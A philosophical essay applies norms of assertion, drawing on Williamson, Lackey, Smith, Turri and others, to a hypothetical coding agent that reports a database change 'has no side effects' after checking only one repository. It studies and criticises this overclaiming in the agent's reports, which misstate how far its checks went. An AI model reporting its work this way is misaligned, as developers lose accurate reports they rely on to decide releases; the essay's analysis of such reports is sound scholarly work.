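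The variant is still demanding. A person isn't in a position to know something if it is false, if she would be right about it only by luck, as in Gettier cases, or if she would have to inquire further to know it. For example, someone who could look up the capital of Estonia but hasn't isn't yet in a position to know what it is.

The variant also explains Moore's paradox. Jimmy is in a position to know that there is no Santa, and also that he doesn't know this. But he can't be in a position to know both together, because nobody can know both that something is true and that they themselves don't know it. The same applies to "It has no side effects, but I don't know whether it does."

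The verdicts on the five cases stay the same, but fewer of them depend on what goes on inside the agent. In Case A, the record puts the agent in a position to know that the change is safe, so it may say so even if it has no beliefs. The reports in Cases D and E are still improper because they are false, and the report in Case B is still improper because it is true by luck. In Case C, the agent could have asked the other teams and learned that none of them used the column. But being able to ask does not put the agent in a position to know, just as being able to look up a fact about Estonia does not. The agent was therefore not in a position to know unless the repository already provided enough evidence.

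This is difficult to apply to agents because Willard-Kyle holds a speaker's access to the world fixed while varying the rest of her psychology, and deliberately leaves open what that access consists of. It might be her evidence, or her evidence together with her abilities. Suppose the agent runs a command whose output lists every program that reads the column, but doesn't take the list into account when it writes its report. It was in a position to know if everything in its record counts as its evidence, but perhaps not if only what it can use counts. On either view, a list in a file it never opened would not put it in a position to know.

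## Justification norms

McKinnon (2012), in *Reasonable Assertions*, uses an example like this one to contrast the knowledge norm with justification norms. A new colleague asks a lecturer when the department meeting starts. She tells him 3:30, the usual time and the one in her memo, but someone has just moved the meeting to 4:00 and no notice has gone out yet. Defenders of the knowledge norm call her answer improper, though they don't blame her for it, while defenders of justification norms call it proper and add only that it would have been better if it had been true.

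McKinnon thinks people who require truth confuse the goal of an activity with its rules. A gambler's goal is to win, but whether her bet was sensible depends on what she could gain or lose and how likely each outcome was on her evidence, not on whether she won. The lecturer's assertion was like a sensible bet that lost, as was the claim of the agent in Case E, whose record had a fault that nobody could have noticed. The agent in Cases B, C and D is more like a gambler who places the same bet three times and wins twice.

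### Four versions

The main justification norms differ in what they require besides good reasons:

| Version | Assert p only if | Must the speaker believe p? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable to believe | it is reasonable for you to believe p, and you would assert it at least partly for that reason | No |
| Rationally credible | p is rationally credible to you | No |
| Justified belief | you justifiably believe p | Yes |
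| Able to give reasons | you can give reasons for p that are good enough for the conversation | Not necessarily |

Lackey defends the first version. Her best-known example is Stella, a schoolteacher and devout creationist. Stella accepts that the evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion, meaning that the speaker asserts a claim because she is aware that the evidence strongly supports it, but doesn't believe it for reasons unrelated to evidence. Tebben's *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm* discusses the example at length. If Stella speaks properly, a speaker needn't believe what she asserts, and she needn't know it either, assuming that knowledge requires belief.

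Turri gave people stories like Lackey's story about Stella. Most of them thought that the speaker believed what she said, even when the story stated that she didn't. Tebben replies that these people rejected part of Lackey's story, so their verdicts are about a different one. Turri also suggests that Stella is only speaking for her school, as a copywriter speaks for a toothpaste manufacturer. Tebben answers with Bruno, who believes that his life will be miserable but knows that his depression causes this belief. Trying to be truthful, Bruno tells his wife that he has a happy future, because he has a loving family and a stable job. He isn't speaking for anyone else. Tebben still keeps the knowledge norm, by arguing that knowledge requires commitment to a claim rather than belief in it.

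Lackey's version of the norm depends on why an AI agent makes a claim, and little on whether the agent has beliefs. Its second condition, which Willard-Kyle quotes, is that the speaker would assert the claim at least partly because it is reasonable to believe. An agent that ends every report with "This change is safe", regardless of what it found, breaks the norm even in Case A, where it has a complete record.

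Igor Douven defends the second version. Simion, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility*, sets out his argument for it roughly as follows:

1. Do something only if it is rational for you to do it.
2. So assert p only if it is rational for you to assert p.
3. Believing p is asserting p to yourself.
4. If it is rational for you to assert p, it is rational for you to assert p to yourself.
5. So assert p only if it is rational for you to believe p.

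Simion objects that line 5 leaves open when it is rational to believe something. Douven and Lackey mean justification good enough that only falsehood or Gettier-style luck could keep the belief from being knowledge. But Williamson thinks it is rational to believe only what one knows, so he could accept line 5 and keep the knowledge norm. Christoph Kelp also doubts the link between assertion and belief. If someone offered a person a million true beliefs for asserting that two plus two equals five, the assertion would serve her pursuit of truth very well, but she would still have no reason to believe what she asserted.

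In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, Kvanvig (2009) argues that any epistemic limits on proper assertion concern justification rather than knowledge. He holds that proper assertion requires justified belief. Hill and Schechter suggest much the same rule but doubt it is the whole truth about assertion.

Gerken (2012), in *Discursive justification and skepticism*, defends the fourth version for conversations in which people expect speakers to back up what they say. He illustrates it with Laurence BonJour's character Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects but has no evidence that he has this power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Gerken allows that this belief may have a kind of warrant, because it comes from a reliable ability. But Norman can't give any reason for it, so he shouldn't flatly assert it to people who expect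 reasons.

A coding agent could be in Norman's position. Training on a vast amount of code might have made it very good at recognising harmless renamings, although it can't explain how. Gerken's norm would then forbid an unqualified "This change is safe", even if the agent was nearly always right.

The opposite failing may be more common, since language models produce reasons easily. Gerken prioritizes how well reasons support a claim over how well they persuade. A nuclear physicist can meet his requirement with reasons her audience doesn't understand, but a slick politician can't meet it with convincing pseudo-reasons. "All tests pass" is a real reason to think the repository still works, but as a reason to think nothing anywhere has broken, it may persuade a busy developer without giving her much support.

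McKinnon's own norm is looser, since it sometimes lets a speaker rely on reasons that only the hearer has. A teacher may tell young pupils that electrons circle the nucleus, as in Bohr's model, despite knowing this is false, because the pupils can reasonably believe it. This example is a poor guide to agents' reports, because a developer who already had good reasons to think that no other team used the column would hardly need the agent to tell her.

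### Same grounds, same verdict

The agent has the same grounds in Cases B, C and D, so its report has the same status in all three under each of the four norms. In Cases A and E the agent relied on what looked like a complete record, and both reports are proper if it had good reason to trust that record. The agent in Case E doesn't need an excuse, because it hasn't broken the norm.

Smith (2022), in *Two accounts of assertion*, gives an argument that helps to explain why Case E differs from Case D. Suppose a walker sees a dog disguised as a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the meadow. There is one, but it is behind a hill. The walker's belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge. She couldn't have deliberately put herself in this situation, because if she had disguised the dog and hidden the sheep herself, she would have known that there was a sheep in the meadow. Smith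 thinks that justified false beliefs are similar, because they too depend on abnormal circumstances that the believer is unaware of and can't control.

By contrast, anyone can set out to believe purely because of the odds that a lottery ticket will lose. Smith concludes that this belief is unjustified, rather than justified but unlucky. He thinks that nobody can aim for justified belief without aiming for knowledge. He compares this to a runner who can't control her rivals. She has to do exactly the same things to finish in the fastest possible time as to win in the fastest possible time, although she might achieve only the first.

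No agent could set out to be in Case E, because it would have to know about the fault in its record. But an agent could easily set out to have the grounds it has in Cases B, C and D by deciding not to look outside the repository. By Smith's test, its position in those cases looks more like the ticket holder's than the walker's.

Defenders of justification norms must still explain why a false report needs correcting if making it was not improper. Kvanvig distinguishes taking back what one said from taking back the act of saying it. The lecturer should tell her colleague that the meeting is at 4:00, but she needn't concede that she should have kept quiet. Simion denies that there are two things to take back, and explains the difference by separating what is wrong from what is blameworthy. Kvanvig defends his distinction in *Reply to Simion*. If he is right, the agent in Case E should withdraw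 only the content of its report, whereas the agent in Case D, if its claim was unjustified, should also admit that it should not have made it.

### Moore's sentences without the knowledge norm

Under the knowledge norm, a short proof shows that nobody can properly assert "It has no side effects, but I don't know whether it does." The proof fails under a norm that requires only justified belief. Someone can justifiably but mistakenly believe that she doesn't know p, so being justified in believing p doesn't contradict being justified in believing that she doesn't know it.

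Smith explains the oddity differently. New information can undermine a person's grounds for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. For example, someone who learns that her thermometer is broken loses her reason to think it is 20 degrees outside, but she hasn't learned that it is warmer or colder. Smith proposes that learning one doesn't know p undermines one's grounds for p in this way. If so, nobody can justifiably believe both halves of the sentence at once.

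Simion thinks that the rational credibility norm falls far short of explaining such sentences, and Douven conceded in 2006 that the knowledge norm explained them better. Douven has a more plausible account of why people ask "How do you know?". He says that we live in a mostly friendly environment where people usually know what they assert, so a hearer naturally assumes that the speaker knows.

If Smith is right, the two norms are closer in practice than they first appear, because an agent with good reason to think it doesn't know whether other programs will break is no longer justified in saying that none will.

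### An argument against the agent

The case against the report in Cases B, C and D does not depend on whether the report is true:

1. "This has no side effects" is about the whole environment.
2. The agent's grounds concern only part of the environment.
3. The agent can tell that its view is partial.
4. If a speaker can tell that her grounds are silent about part of what a claim covers, they don't justify the claim unless she has background information about that part.
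5. So, unless the agent has such information, its claim is unjustified.

Premise 1 is true if the developer asked whether she could release the change, but not if she asked only about the repository.

Premise 2 can fail because a repository may contain evidence about things outside it. For example, an agent might find a configuration file showing that the database accepts connections from only one program, or a comment with a warning that the finance team reads this table. The agent would then have grounds that extend beyond the code it edited. The premise is true in Cases B, C and D because, by stipulation, the agent's grounds bore only on the repository.

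Premise 3 is harder to assess. The agent's model might contain the repository and the database, with no hint that anybody else uses either. But the agent can have evidence that its model is incomplete without having any evidence of the billing job in particular. A coding agent usually does, because its own record lists files from only one repository and companies often connect several programs to one database. If the developer told the agent that this repository was the company's entire system, however, and the agent had no reason to doubt her, then premise 3 is false and the agent is about as well justified as it is in Case E.

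The premise is about what the agent can tell from its record and general knowledge, whether or not it has drawn the conclusion. A different agent might have all the same evidence and never draw it. If justification depended only on what an agent had noticed, an agent that noticed less could justify a blanket claim more easily. But a plumber who has never thought about carbon monoxide is in no better position than his colleagues to call a boiler safe.

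Premise 4 allows ordinary generalisations when the speaker has the background information it requires. A cook can taste one spoonful of soup and say that the whole pot is salty enough because she knows that she stirred it. A woman who boils a kettle can say, without asking her neighbours, that this did them no harm because she knows enough about kettles. But the cook's spoonful gives her no information about a pot in someone else's kitchen, and passing the repository's tests similarly gives no information about other teams' programs.

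An agent can also get background information from statistics, such as the share of the company's renamings that broke another team's program (4%). Premise 4 then no longer counts against the agent, but the information must still be good enough to justify an unqualified claim.

### How probable is probable enough?

On a common view, a belief is justified if it is sufficiently likely to be true, given the evidence. Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability*, opposes this view but grants that it is natural, because if justification doesn't require certainty, it might seem to require only a low enough risk of error. With that 4% base rate and perfect tests of the repository, the probability of "no side effects" was about 95.7%. On this view, an agent may then make the claim if the threshold for justification is 95%, but not if it is 99%.

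Suppose the threshold is 95%, and the agent makes 100 such claims about 100 separate renamings. Each claim has a probability of 90/94, or about 95.7%. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is:

> (90/94)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3%.

The agent should expect about four of the hundred reports to be false. Each report passes the threshold, but the combined claim "None of these hundred changes has a side effect" falls far below it. For the combined claim to reach 95%, each report would need a probability of about 99.95%.

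In the preface paradox, an author stands by every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. She seems justified in believing each statement, but not in believing that all of them are true. In Hill and Schechter's version, a person considers the conjunction of everything she counts as knowing. She knows that she occasionally makes mistakes, so they think inferring the whole conjunction would be "the height of arrogance."

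Someone who accepts a threshold can keep it despite this result by refusing to combine justified claims, just as Hill and Schechter refuse to combine known ones. But a manager who releases a hundred changes together because each has a justified report saying it is safe is relying on the claim that all hundred are safe, which nobody was justified in making. The 1.3% figure assumes independence. If the hundred renamings were either all safe or all unsafe, for example because one unseen program read either all the columns or none of them, the chance that every report was true would still be about 95.7%.

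The threshold view also has trouble with claims that nobody would make. Smith imagines somebody about to flip 100 fair coins. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of heads and tails, so any particular sequence almost certainly won't come up. On the threshold view, a person is justified in believing of each sequence that it won't come up, even though one of them must. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because we can always add more coins.

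### Errors that would need explaining

Under Smith's alternative, normic support, a person is justified in believing p if, given her evidence, it would be less normal for p to be false than true. By "less normal" he means that it would need more explanation, not that it would happen less often. *Justification, knowledge, and normality* quotes his example of Tim, who might normally be home by six even if he isn't particularly often. When Tim is late, there will be a reason, such as a traffic jam or a meeting that overran.

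No sequence of coin flips needs more explanation than any other, so on Smith's theory, no one is justified in believing that a given sequence won't come up. The same applies to believing that a given lottery ticket will lose. Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* compares the difference between justification and mere likelihood to the difference between a law that holds other things being equal and a bare statistic. If ravens are black, other things being equal, a white raven needs explaining, but drawing a white marble from a jar in which 96% are black does not.

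A shared database is like the jar, because it would need no special explanation if another team's program read this column. The agent in Cases B, C and D therefore lacks normic support for "no side effects", even if it has seen the company's statistics and calculated a probability of 95.7%. In Cases A and E, the agent had what looked like a complete record, so an unlisted program would need explaining. Somebody must have left it out, or the system that compiled the record must have failed. If teams consistently followed a rule against sharing the database, another team's program reading the column would also need explaining.

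Normic support fits the distinction between the cases well, but it can favour the less reliable claim. Suppose one agent consults a record that omits a program one time in ten, always because of some identifiable fault, and has no reason to suspect this. Another agent relies on statistics showing that only one renaming in a million breaks anything. Normic support favours the first agent's claim, but most developers would rather rely on the second's. The theory's advantage is that when the first agent is wrong, there is a fault to find and repair, but this helps little if faults are frequent.

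*Justification, knowledge, and normality* raises a further objection, that normic support gives the wrong result in preface cases. If each of a hundred claims is true in all the most normal situations that fit the evidence, then all hundred are true together in those situations. On this theory, an agent with a hundred records that look complete would be justified in saying that none of its hundred changes has a side effect. Yet anyone with enough experience of such records would expect one of them to have a fault. The threshold view handles this case better than normic support does, though it does worse with the coins.

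A team can use different theories for different purposes. It could allow an agent to call a single change safe without qualification only if the agent's evidence means that an error would need explaining, and it could also track how often such claims turn out to be false. An agent with only the repository and its tests would not meet that requirement and would have no figures on how often such claims are false.

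### Evidence the agent should have had

People sometimes criticise a speaker for not having evidence that she should have had. If a doctor prescribes a drug without looking at the patient's notes, it is a poor defence that nothing she had read mentioned an allergy, and we say that she "should have known". Goldberg argues that when others are entitled to expect a person to have certain evidence, that evidence can defeat her justification even though she doesn't have it.

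An expectation that an agent ask other teams before calling an action safe can only count against its justification for that claim. An agent that should have asked but didn't gains no justification from the reassuring answer the teams would have given, just as being able to ask doesn't put it in a position to know.

This kind of defeat also complicates the rule that the same grounds lead to the same verdict. If the agent had asked the other teams, their answer would have counted against its claim only in Case D. If it matters what that evidence would have shown, the report in Case D has an additional fault. The earlier argument against the other two reports still holds, because it relied only on the grounds the agent had.

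The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a norm of assertion, also Goldberg's, on which the standard a speaker must meet depends on what everyone in the conversation can reasonably take to be common ground. This includes what the hearer needs to know and how good the available information is likely to be. A developer about to release a change needs to know whether it will break other teams' programs, and in most companies somebody can tell her. If an agent tells her without qualification that the change is safe, she can reasonably assume that the agent has looked into this.

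Many agents, however, work in a restricted environment from which they can't see other repositories or contact other teams. It would be unreasonable to expect an agent to check files its operators have blocked it from reading, so it can answer the charge that it should have known about the billing job. But being unable to check for a problem is not evidence that there isn't one, and the agent still has no grounds for a claim about what it can't see.

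We can still expect the agent to do what it can. It may be able to ask the developer whether other teams use the database, and her answer might settle the matter. If it is working overnight with nobody to ask, it can still say how far its checks went. According to Gerken, how good a speaker's reasons must be depends partly on what further evidence is available and what else the speaker could assert, including a qualified version of the same claim. An agent without access has less evidence available, but it can write "I could not check programs outside this repository" as easily as any other agent.

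The operators who locked the files also have expectations to meet. They know, or could easily find out, what the agent can't see, and they can have someone else check it. If they instead instruct the agent to end each report with a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", they rule out the qualified answer that its grounds would support. The verdict "safe" would still be unjustified in Cases B, C and D, but much of the criticism should go to the people who designed the report format.

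## The truth norm, the belief norm and experiments on ordinary judgement

In Cases B and C, the agent examined only the repository but correctly reported that the change was safe. If its operators insist on a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", it could defend its report by pointing out that the verdict was right. Under the truth norm this is a complete defence, and the belief norm requires even less.

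### Predicting without knowing

In *Must we know what we say?*, Weiner (2005) argues that speakers don't in general have to know what they assert. He proposes a single general norm for assertions, that they be true, and attributes any further requirements to the norms that govern all conversation.

One of his examples is a prediction, which Benton (2012) examines in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*. Captain Jack Aubrey, who has long experience of fighting the French navy, has spent the day with young Lieutenant Pullings watching ships manoeuvre off Mauritius. At two in the afternoon Aubrey says, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." He hasn't intercepted their orders, so he doesn't know this, even if he turns out to be right. Yet it seems perfectly proper for him to say it.

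"This change is safe" is also largely a prediction. If a prediction only has to come true to be permissible, the agent may make the claim in Cases A, B and C but not in Cases D and E, where a program breaks.

Benton replies that Pullings can fairly ask, "How do you know?" In Weiner's own continuation of the story, Aubrey admits that he doesn't know and says his prediction is that they will. Benton takes the words "my prediction is" as a retreat from the original claim. He thinks the flat prediction sounded acceptable only because the decision was urgent and everyone understood that nobody would know in time. Turri (2016), in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, recalls facing the same challenge on the way to hospital for the birth of a child. He said they would be there in ten minutes, and when his two-year-old daughter asked how he knew, he had no ready answer. Cariani takes a middle position,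 that only some predictions are also assertions.

However we classify Aubrey's remark, it does little to defend the agent's claim. Aubrey is talking about the French, and he has years of experience of them, while the agent in Cases B and C has no experience of other teams' programs. Pullings can also see that Aubrey is relying on judgement, whereas a developer who reads "This has no side effects" can't tell whether the agent asked anyone.

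### A permission the speaker doesn't have

In *Stick to the Facts*, Whiting defends a stronger version of the truth norm, under which a speaker may assert that p if and only if p is true. As with Williamson's rule, a speaker may still have other reasons, such as loyalty, to keep quiet.

The obvious objection is that this rule allows people to assert things out of wishful thinking, provided they turn out to be right. Whiting answers that there can be a warrant for an act, by which he means a permission, without the person having that warrant. A new film may be a reason for Hayley to go to the cinema even if she has never heard of it, but she can't go for that reason unless she knows the film is showing.

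Another of his examples is close to Case B. Pip saw what looked like chocolate in the cupboard, so he opened the door to get some. He had seen toy food, but there happened to be real chocolate hidden at the back. Pip's belief that there was chocolate in the cupboard was true, and he had good grounds for it. Even so, it seems wrong to say that he opened the cupboard because there was chocolate in it.

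In Cases B and C, then, the absence of side effects permits the report, but the agent doesn't know that there are none, so it can't be acting on that permission. Similarly, a man who climbs into a garden without knowing that the owner has posted him an invitation is allowed to be there, but doesn't know what permits him.

Whiting uses the same distinction to explain the evidence for the knowledge norm. He thinks people who ask "How do you know?" want to find out whether the speaker has the warrant, not whether there is one. He then argues against the norm that, if knowledge were itself the warrant, a speaker would have to know that she knew in order to have it. We should then expect people to ask, "Do you know that you know the bank is closed?", but they hardly ever do, and the question would usually seem excessive.

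Whiting sees that someone could use his argument to bring back the knowledge norm. If nobody should assert anything without having the warrant for it, and having the warrant requires knowledge, then nobody should assert what she doesn't know. He avoids this conclusion by denying that people should act only on permissions they have. He also thinks false assertions are clearly bad because they mislead people, but that it is hard to see what is bad about true ones the speaker didn't know to be true.

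He has a point about any single report. The developer in Cases B and C came to no harm by believing the agent. But she has to decide whether to rely on a report before she knows if it is true, and the report in Case D has the same wording. A norm that permits the report if it is true can't help her decide, because neither she nor the agent knows whether it is.

### Reason to think the claim is true

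Most defenders of a truth norm would still want to criticise a speaker who was right by chance. DeRose's secondary propriety allows this, because it requires the speaker to have reason to think that she meets the norm. Williamson, whose argument Whiting reports, derives such requirements from a general principle about responsibility, that if you should do something only when a condition holds, you should do it only when you have evidence that it does. His example is that if we shouldn't bury the living, we should bury someone only if we have evidence that she is dead. An undertaker who doesn't check has acted irresponsibly even if the person in the coffin is dead, and the agent in Cases B and C is in a similar position.

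Weiner also uses secondary propriety to explain how a true assertion can mislead. Hearers expect a speaker to have the grounds that such a claim would most likely rest on. A developer who reads "no side effects" would expect the agent to have done some checking of the programs that use the column. The report in Cases B and C is therefore true but gives a false impression of what the agent checked.

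Whiting objects that speakers can normally cancel what they imply. A referee can write that Jones has nice handwriting and add that he doesn't mean to imply Jones is a poor philosopher. By the same reasoning, the agent could write, "This has no side effects, but I don't mean to imply that I checked." That would correct the false impression, but the developer would still have no reason to believe the claim about side effects. So the report must have some fault besides the false impression.

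The two ideas give these results:

| Case | Is the report true? | Does the agent have good reason to think so? | Does it have the warrant, in Whiting's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | Probably not |
| D | No | No | No |
| E | No | Yes | No |

The answers about good reasons are the same as the verdicts of the justification norms, so defenders of the truth norm may seem to have rejected those norms and then readopted them under another name. This is largely true for Cases B and C, since both sides would tell the agent to check more or claim less next time. But defenders of a justification norm would say the agent should not have made the report at all, while defenders of the truth norm would say the report was fine and the agent was careless in making it.

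The two approaches also disagree about Case E, where the agent needs an excuse under the truth norm but not under a justification norm.

Secondary propriety is also easier to satisfy than the knowledge norm. Williamson points out that if the basic rule is truth, a speaker only needs evidence that makes the claim very probable, which would allow someone to say flatly that a lottery ticket has lost. Suppose an agent has perfect tests of the repository and has the company's record of past renamings, and on that basis estimates a 95.7% probability of no side effects. It arguably has good reason to think its report is true, but it doesn't know that it is.

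A team that enforced only the basic rule and ignored secondary propriety would correct the agent after Case D but not after Cases B and C. The agent did the same thing in all three cases, so the team would be rewarding it for luck.

### Saying what you believe

The belief norm is even more lenient. If the agent believes what it writes, its report is proper in all five cases, including the two where a program breaks. Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) defend a lenient norm in *Assertion is Weak*, arguing that people flatly assert things on weak evidence all the time.

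In one of their examples, John is bringing takeaway food for dinner. Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that it will be Indian, 25% that it will be Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When Mark asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." In another, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. Asked who will win, Jill answers, "It'll be Claire," although Claire's chance is only one in four. Similar claims about the past can sound just as natural, as when people argue about who won an election after the polls have closed but before anyone has counted the votes.

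Mandelkern and Dorst conclude that the basic norm is to say what you believe, and that believing something doesn't take much evidence. They explain this by a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Liam could have said "Indian or Chinese", which had an 80% chance of being true, or named all four cuisines and been certain to be right. But the safer the answer, the less Mark would have learned about dinner.

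"No side effects" is very informative. It rules out damage to anything in the environment, and it takes less effort to write than a careful account of what the agent checked. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a change has no side effects, and that each of six programs has a 10% chance of being the only one to break. "No side effects" is then the most likely of the seven specific answers, much as Claire is the most likely winner. If being informative can make up for being improbable, the agent is allowed to say it, even though the change will probably break something and no developer would want a report written on that basis.

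Mandelkern and Dorst can reply that standards vary with context and are low in the examples because everyone involved understands that little certainty is available. Mark can tell that Liam is guessing. A developer who asks an agent for its best guess is in the same position as Mark, but one who reads the summary of a finished job isn't. If that context calls for a higher standard, Mandelkern and Dorst can agree that the agent should not have made the claim in Cases B and C. But that conclusion would then depend mostly on the context and very little on the rule to say what you believe.

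Some of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples also aren't assertions in the sense used here, which contrasts assertion with guessing. In one, a game-show contestant admits that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. The host tells her to guess, and she says, "The war started in 1760." Mandelkern and Dorst wouldn't mind this objection, because they are studying every use of a declarative sentence to communicate and are happy to call these "sayings" instead. But the agent's report, unlike the contestant's answer, carries no sign that it is a guess.

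### Sincere but careless

On the usual understanding, a liar says something she believes to be false. The agent believes its report, so it isn't lying in any of the five cases, even when the billing job breaks. It would be lying if it wrote "I checked every program that uses this column" while representing, in whatever way it does, that it had looked at only one repository. "This has no side effects" is about the change rather than the agent's own work, so a reader has to infer what the agent did.

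Negligence is a failure to take the care that others can reasonably expect, and it doesn't require any intention to deceive. Suppose a family going on holiday asks a locksmith whether their house is secure. He looks at the front door, assumes that the back door is the same, and says yes. The back door is locked, and nobody breaks in. His answer was true and he believed it, and a court might award the family nothing because they lost nothing, but they would still have good reason to hire someone else next time.

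If the locksmith noticed that he hadn't looked at the back door and said yes anyway, he was reckless rather than forgetful. The same distinction applies to the agent, though it may be hard to draw from a record of commands and files. An agent that never considered other teams' programs could leave the same record as one that considered them and didn't bother to mention them.

### What people think of false claims with good support

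Philosophers on both sides have said that ordinary speakers agree with them. Turri's *The test of truth* (2013) reported the first experiments. Participants read about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps a detailed and extremely accurate inventory. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Turri analysed 61 answers. When the story added that the inventory was wrong, about 80% said that Maria should not tell her guest that she had the watch, compared with 3% when the inventory was right.

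This resembles Case E, because Maria has good reasons for a false claim. Most of the later experiments have the same form. Turri also tested negative claims, which are closer to "no side effects". He gave 116 people seven possible replies for Maria, from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". The most common view was that she should state flatly what the inventory showed if it was right, and say "probably" if it was wrong. This was so whether the inventory showed that she owned the watch or that she didn't.

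Reuter and Brössel (2018), in *No Knowledge Required*, object that "should" can refer to what would serve a person's aims. If someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, the owner should, in one sense, look in the new place, because she would find it there, but she breaks no rule by looking in the old one. They therefore asked some of their 213 participants whether Maria was "permitted" to make the claim. Kneer, in *The norm of assertion*, compared similar wordings in two new stories. In one (337 participants), June reads the time from a stopped station clock. In the other (350 participants), Bob says that his friend drives an American car, not knowing that she has replaced it with a German one.

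| Story | Question about the false claim | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Watch inventory (Turri) | Should she say it? | About 20% |
| Watch database (Reuter and Brössel) | Should she say it? | 18.5% |
| Watch database (Reuter and Brössel) | Was she permitted to say it? | 76.9% |
| Stopped clock (Kneer) | Should she say it? | 65% |
| Stopped clock (Kneer) | Is it permitted or appropriate? | 85% |
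| Friend's car (Kneer) | Should he say it? | 65% |
| Friend's car (Kneer) | Is it appropriate? | 90% |

People were readier to call a false claim permitted or appropriate than to say that the speaker should make it. Permission is the more relevant question, because a rule of the form "assert that p only if" limits when a speaker may assert something. Some participants also seem to have answered the "should" question from their own knowledge of the story. When the inventory was wrong, a surprising number of Turri's participants thought Maria should contradict it, although she had no reason to.

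Turri, in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, found a problem with how Kneer compared judgements about what people may assert with judgements about what they know. Kneer had offered a plain yes or no for assertion, but a choice between "really knows" and "merely believes" for knowledge, which makes people less willing to attribute knowledge. Turri repeated the car story and analysed 185 answers. Among people who read the false version, 93% chose "should" over "should not", but only 22% chose "actually should" over "only thinks he should". With the same kind of change in wording, the share who attributed knowledge fell from 60% to 2%.

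So part of the gap Kneer found was due to the wording. But with plain options for both questions, many more people still approved of Bob's claim than thought he knew it. The contrasting options aren't neutral either, since "only thinks he should" draws attention to Bob's mistake.

A second dispute concerns a sentence in Turri's original story saying that Maria knows her inventory isn't perfect. Reuter and Brössel found that leaving out a similar sentence raised the share who thought she should make the false claim from 18.5% to 62.5%. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* reports an attempt to repeat this result with Turri's exact wording and 210 participants, in which the sentence made no difference. Overall, 18.8% approved of the false claim and 92.7% of the true one.

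*Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* also describes a test in which 399 people judged whether Maria's evidence justified her in saying that she had the watch. Of those who had to choose between "actually does" and "only seems to", 83% chose "actually does" when the claim was true but only 10% when it was false, although her evidence was the same in both versions. Ordinary speakers apparently don't use "justified" quite as philosophers do, so their use of the word is uncertain support for a justification norm.

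Many of these participants lived in the United States. Turri cites work with Korean speakers that also links assertion to knowledge, but Kneer later compared the United States, Germany and Japan and found more support for a norm that requires good reasons than for one that requires truth.

### What people think of true claims without good support

To test cases B and C, we need the opposite kind of story, in which the claim is true but the speaker's reasons are poor. People don't seem to object to a claim just because it is true by luck. In another version of Kneer's story, the clock has stopped at half past five, which happens to be the correct time. Among people asked whether June's claim was permitted or appropriate, 93% approved of it, though only 34% thought she knew the time. But June had good reasons for her claim, because people can normally trust a station clock.

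Reuter and Brössel directly tested whether people think a speaker with poor reasons may say something that happens to be true. In one story, Maria has bought a Rolex and recently seen it in her safe, but she forgets this and tells John there isn't a Rolex in the safe. Unknown to her, a burglar has stolen it, so she is right. Only 25.6% of participants said she was permitted to say this, while 48.8% said she wasn't and the rest were undecided. In a companion story, Maria remembers the watch and says it is in the safe, which is false because a burglar has stolen it, and 90.9% said she was permitted to say so.

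They found much the same with a story about a party. Robert says that Jill is there, having forgotten that she told him she wasn't coming. She has changed her mind and come, so he is right, but only 17.1% of participants thought he was permitted to say it. In a version where he had good reason to expect her but she stayed away, 81.0% thought he was permitted to say it. The two experiments had 87 and 83 participants.

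These results are the opposite of what the truth norm would lead us to expect, but they don't quite settle Cases B and C. Maria and Robert had evidence against what they said and forgot it, whereas the agent had no evidence either way about other teams' programs, so people might judge the agent less harshly. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* adds that the paired stories differed in too many ways, including whether the speaker affirmed or denied something. The answers also included reasons, so a participant who thought that Maria was permitted to speak because she had honestly forgotten could only choose "Yes, because there is no 1990 Rolex Submariner in her safe", "No" or "Other / Don't know".

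Kneer's last experiment is closer to the agent's situation in that the speaker, Carlos, has no evidence against what he says, whereas Maria did. A woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the Paris flight leaves from, and he tells her it is gate 24. In one version he has read this on the monitor. In the other he can't find the flight, but he has a hunch that it is gate 24 and comes to believe it. Of the 149 participants, 93% of those who read the first version approved of his claim, compared with 16% of those who read the second. Yet 85% of the second group accepted that he believed it. This is strong evidence that people expect more than sincerity. But participants weren't told which gate the flight left from, so they weren't judging a claim that they knew to be true.

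The agent checked part of something and made a claim about all of it, which none of these speakers did. Suppose instead that Carlos reads one of two departure screens, sees no cancellations and tells the woman that no flights are cancelled. Half the participants learn that the other screen also showed no cancellations, as in Case C, and half learn that it showed one, as in Case D. If people follow the truth norm, only the second group should object. The results for Maria, Robert and Carlos suggest that many in the first group would object too, though perhaps fewer than objected to the hunch, because here Carlos looked at one screen.

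## Stakes, assurances and written rules on calling something safe

When an electrician tells an apprentice that a cable is safe, the apprentice takes hold of it. People often treat "It is safe" as permission to proceed without further checks. A developer who reads it in an agent's report will probably release the change, and if that breaks a billing job, other people may bear the consequences. So a claim of safety may have to meet a higher standard than a claim that nobody will act on.

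### What a further check is worth

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how strong the evidence must be, given the consequences of being wrong. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

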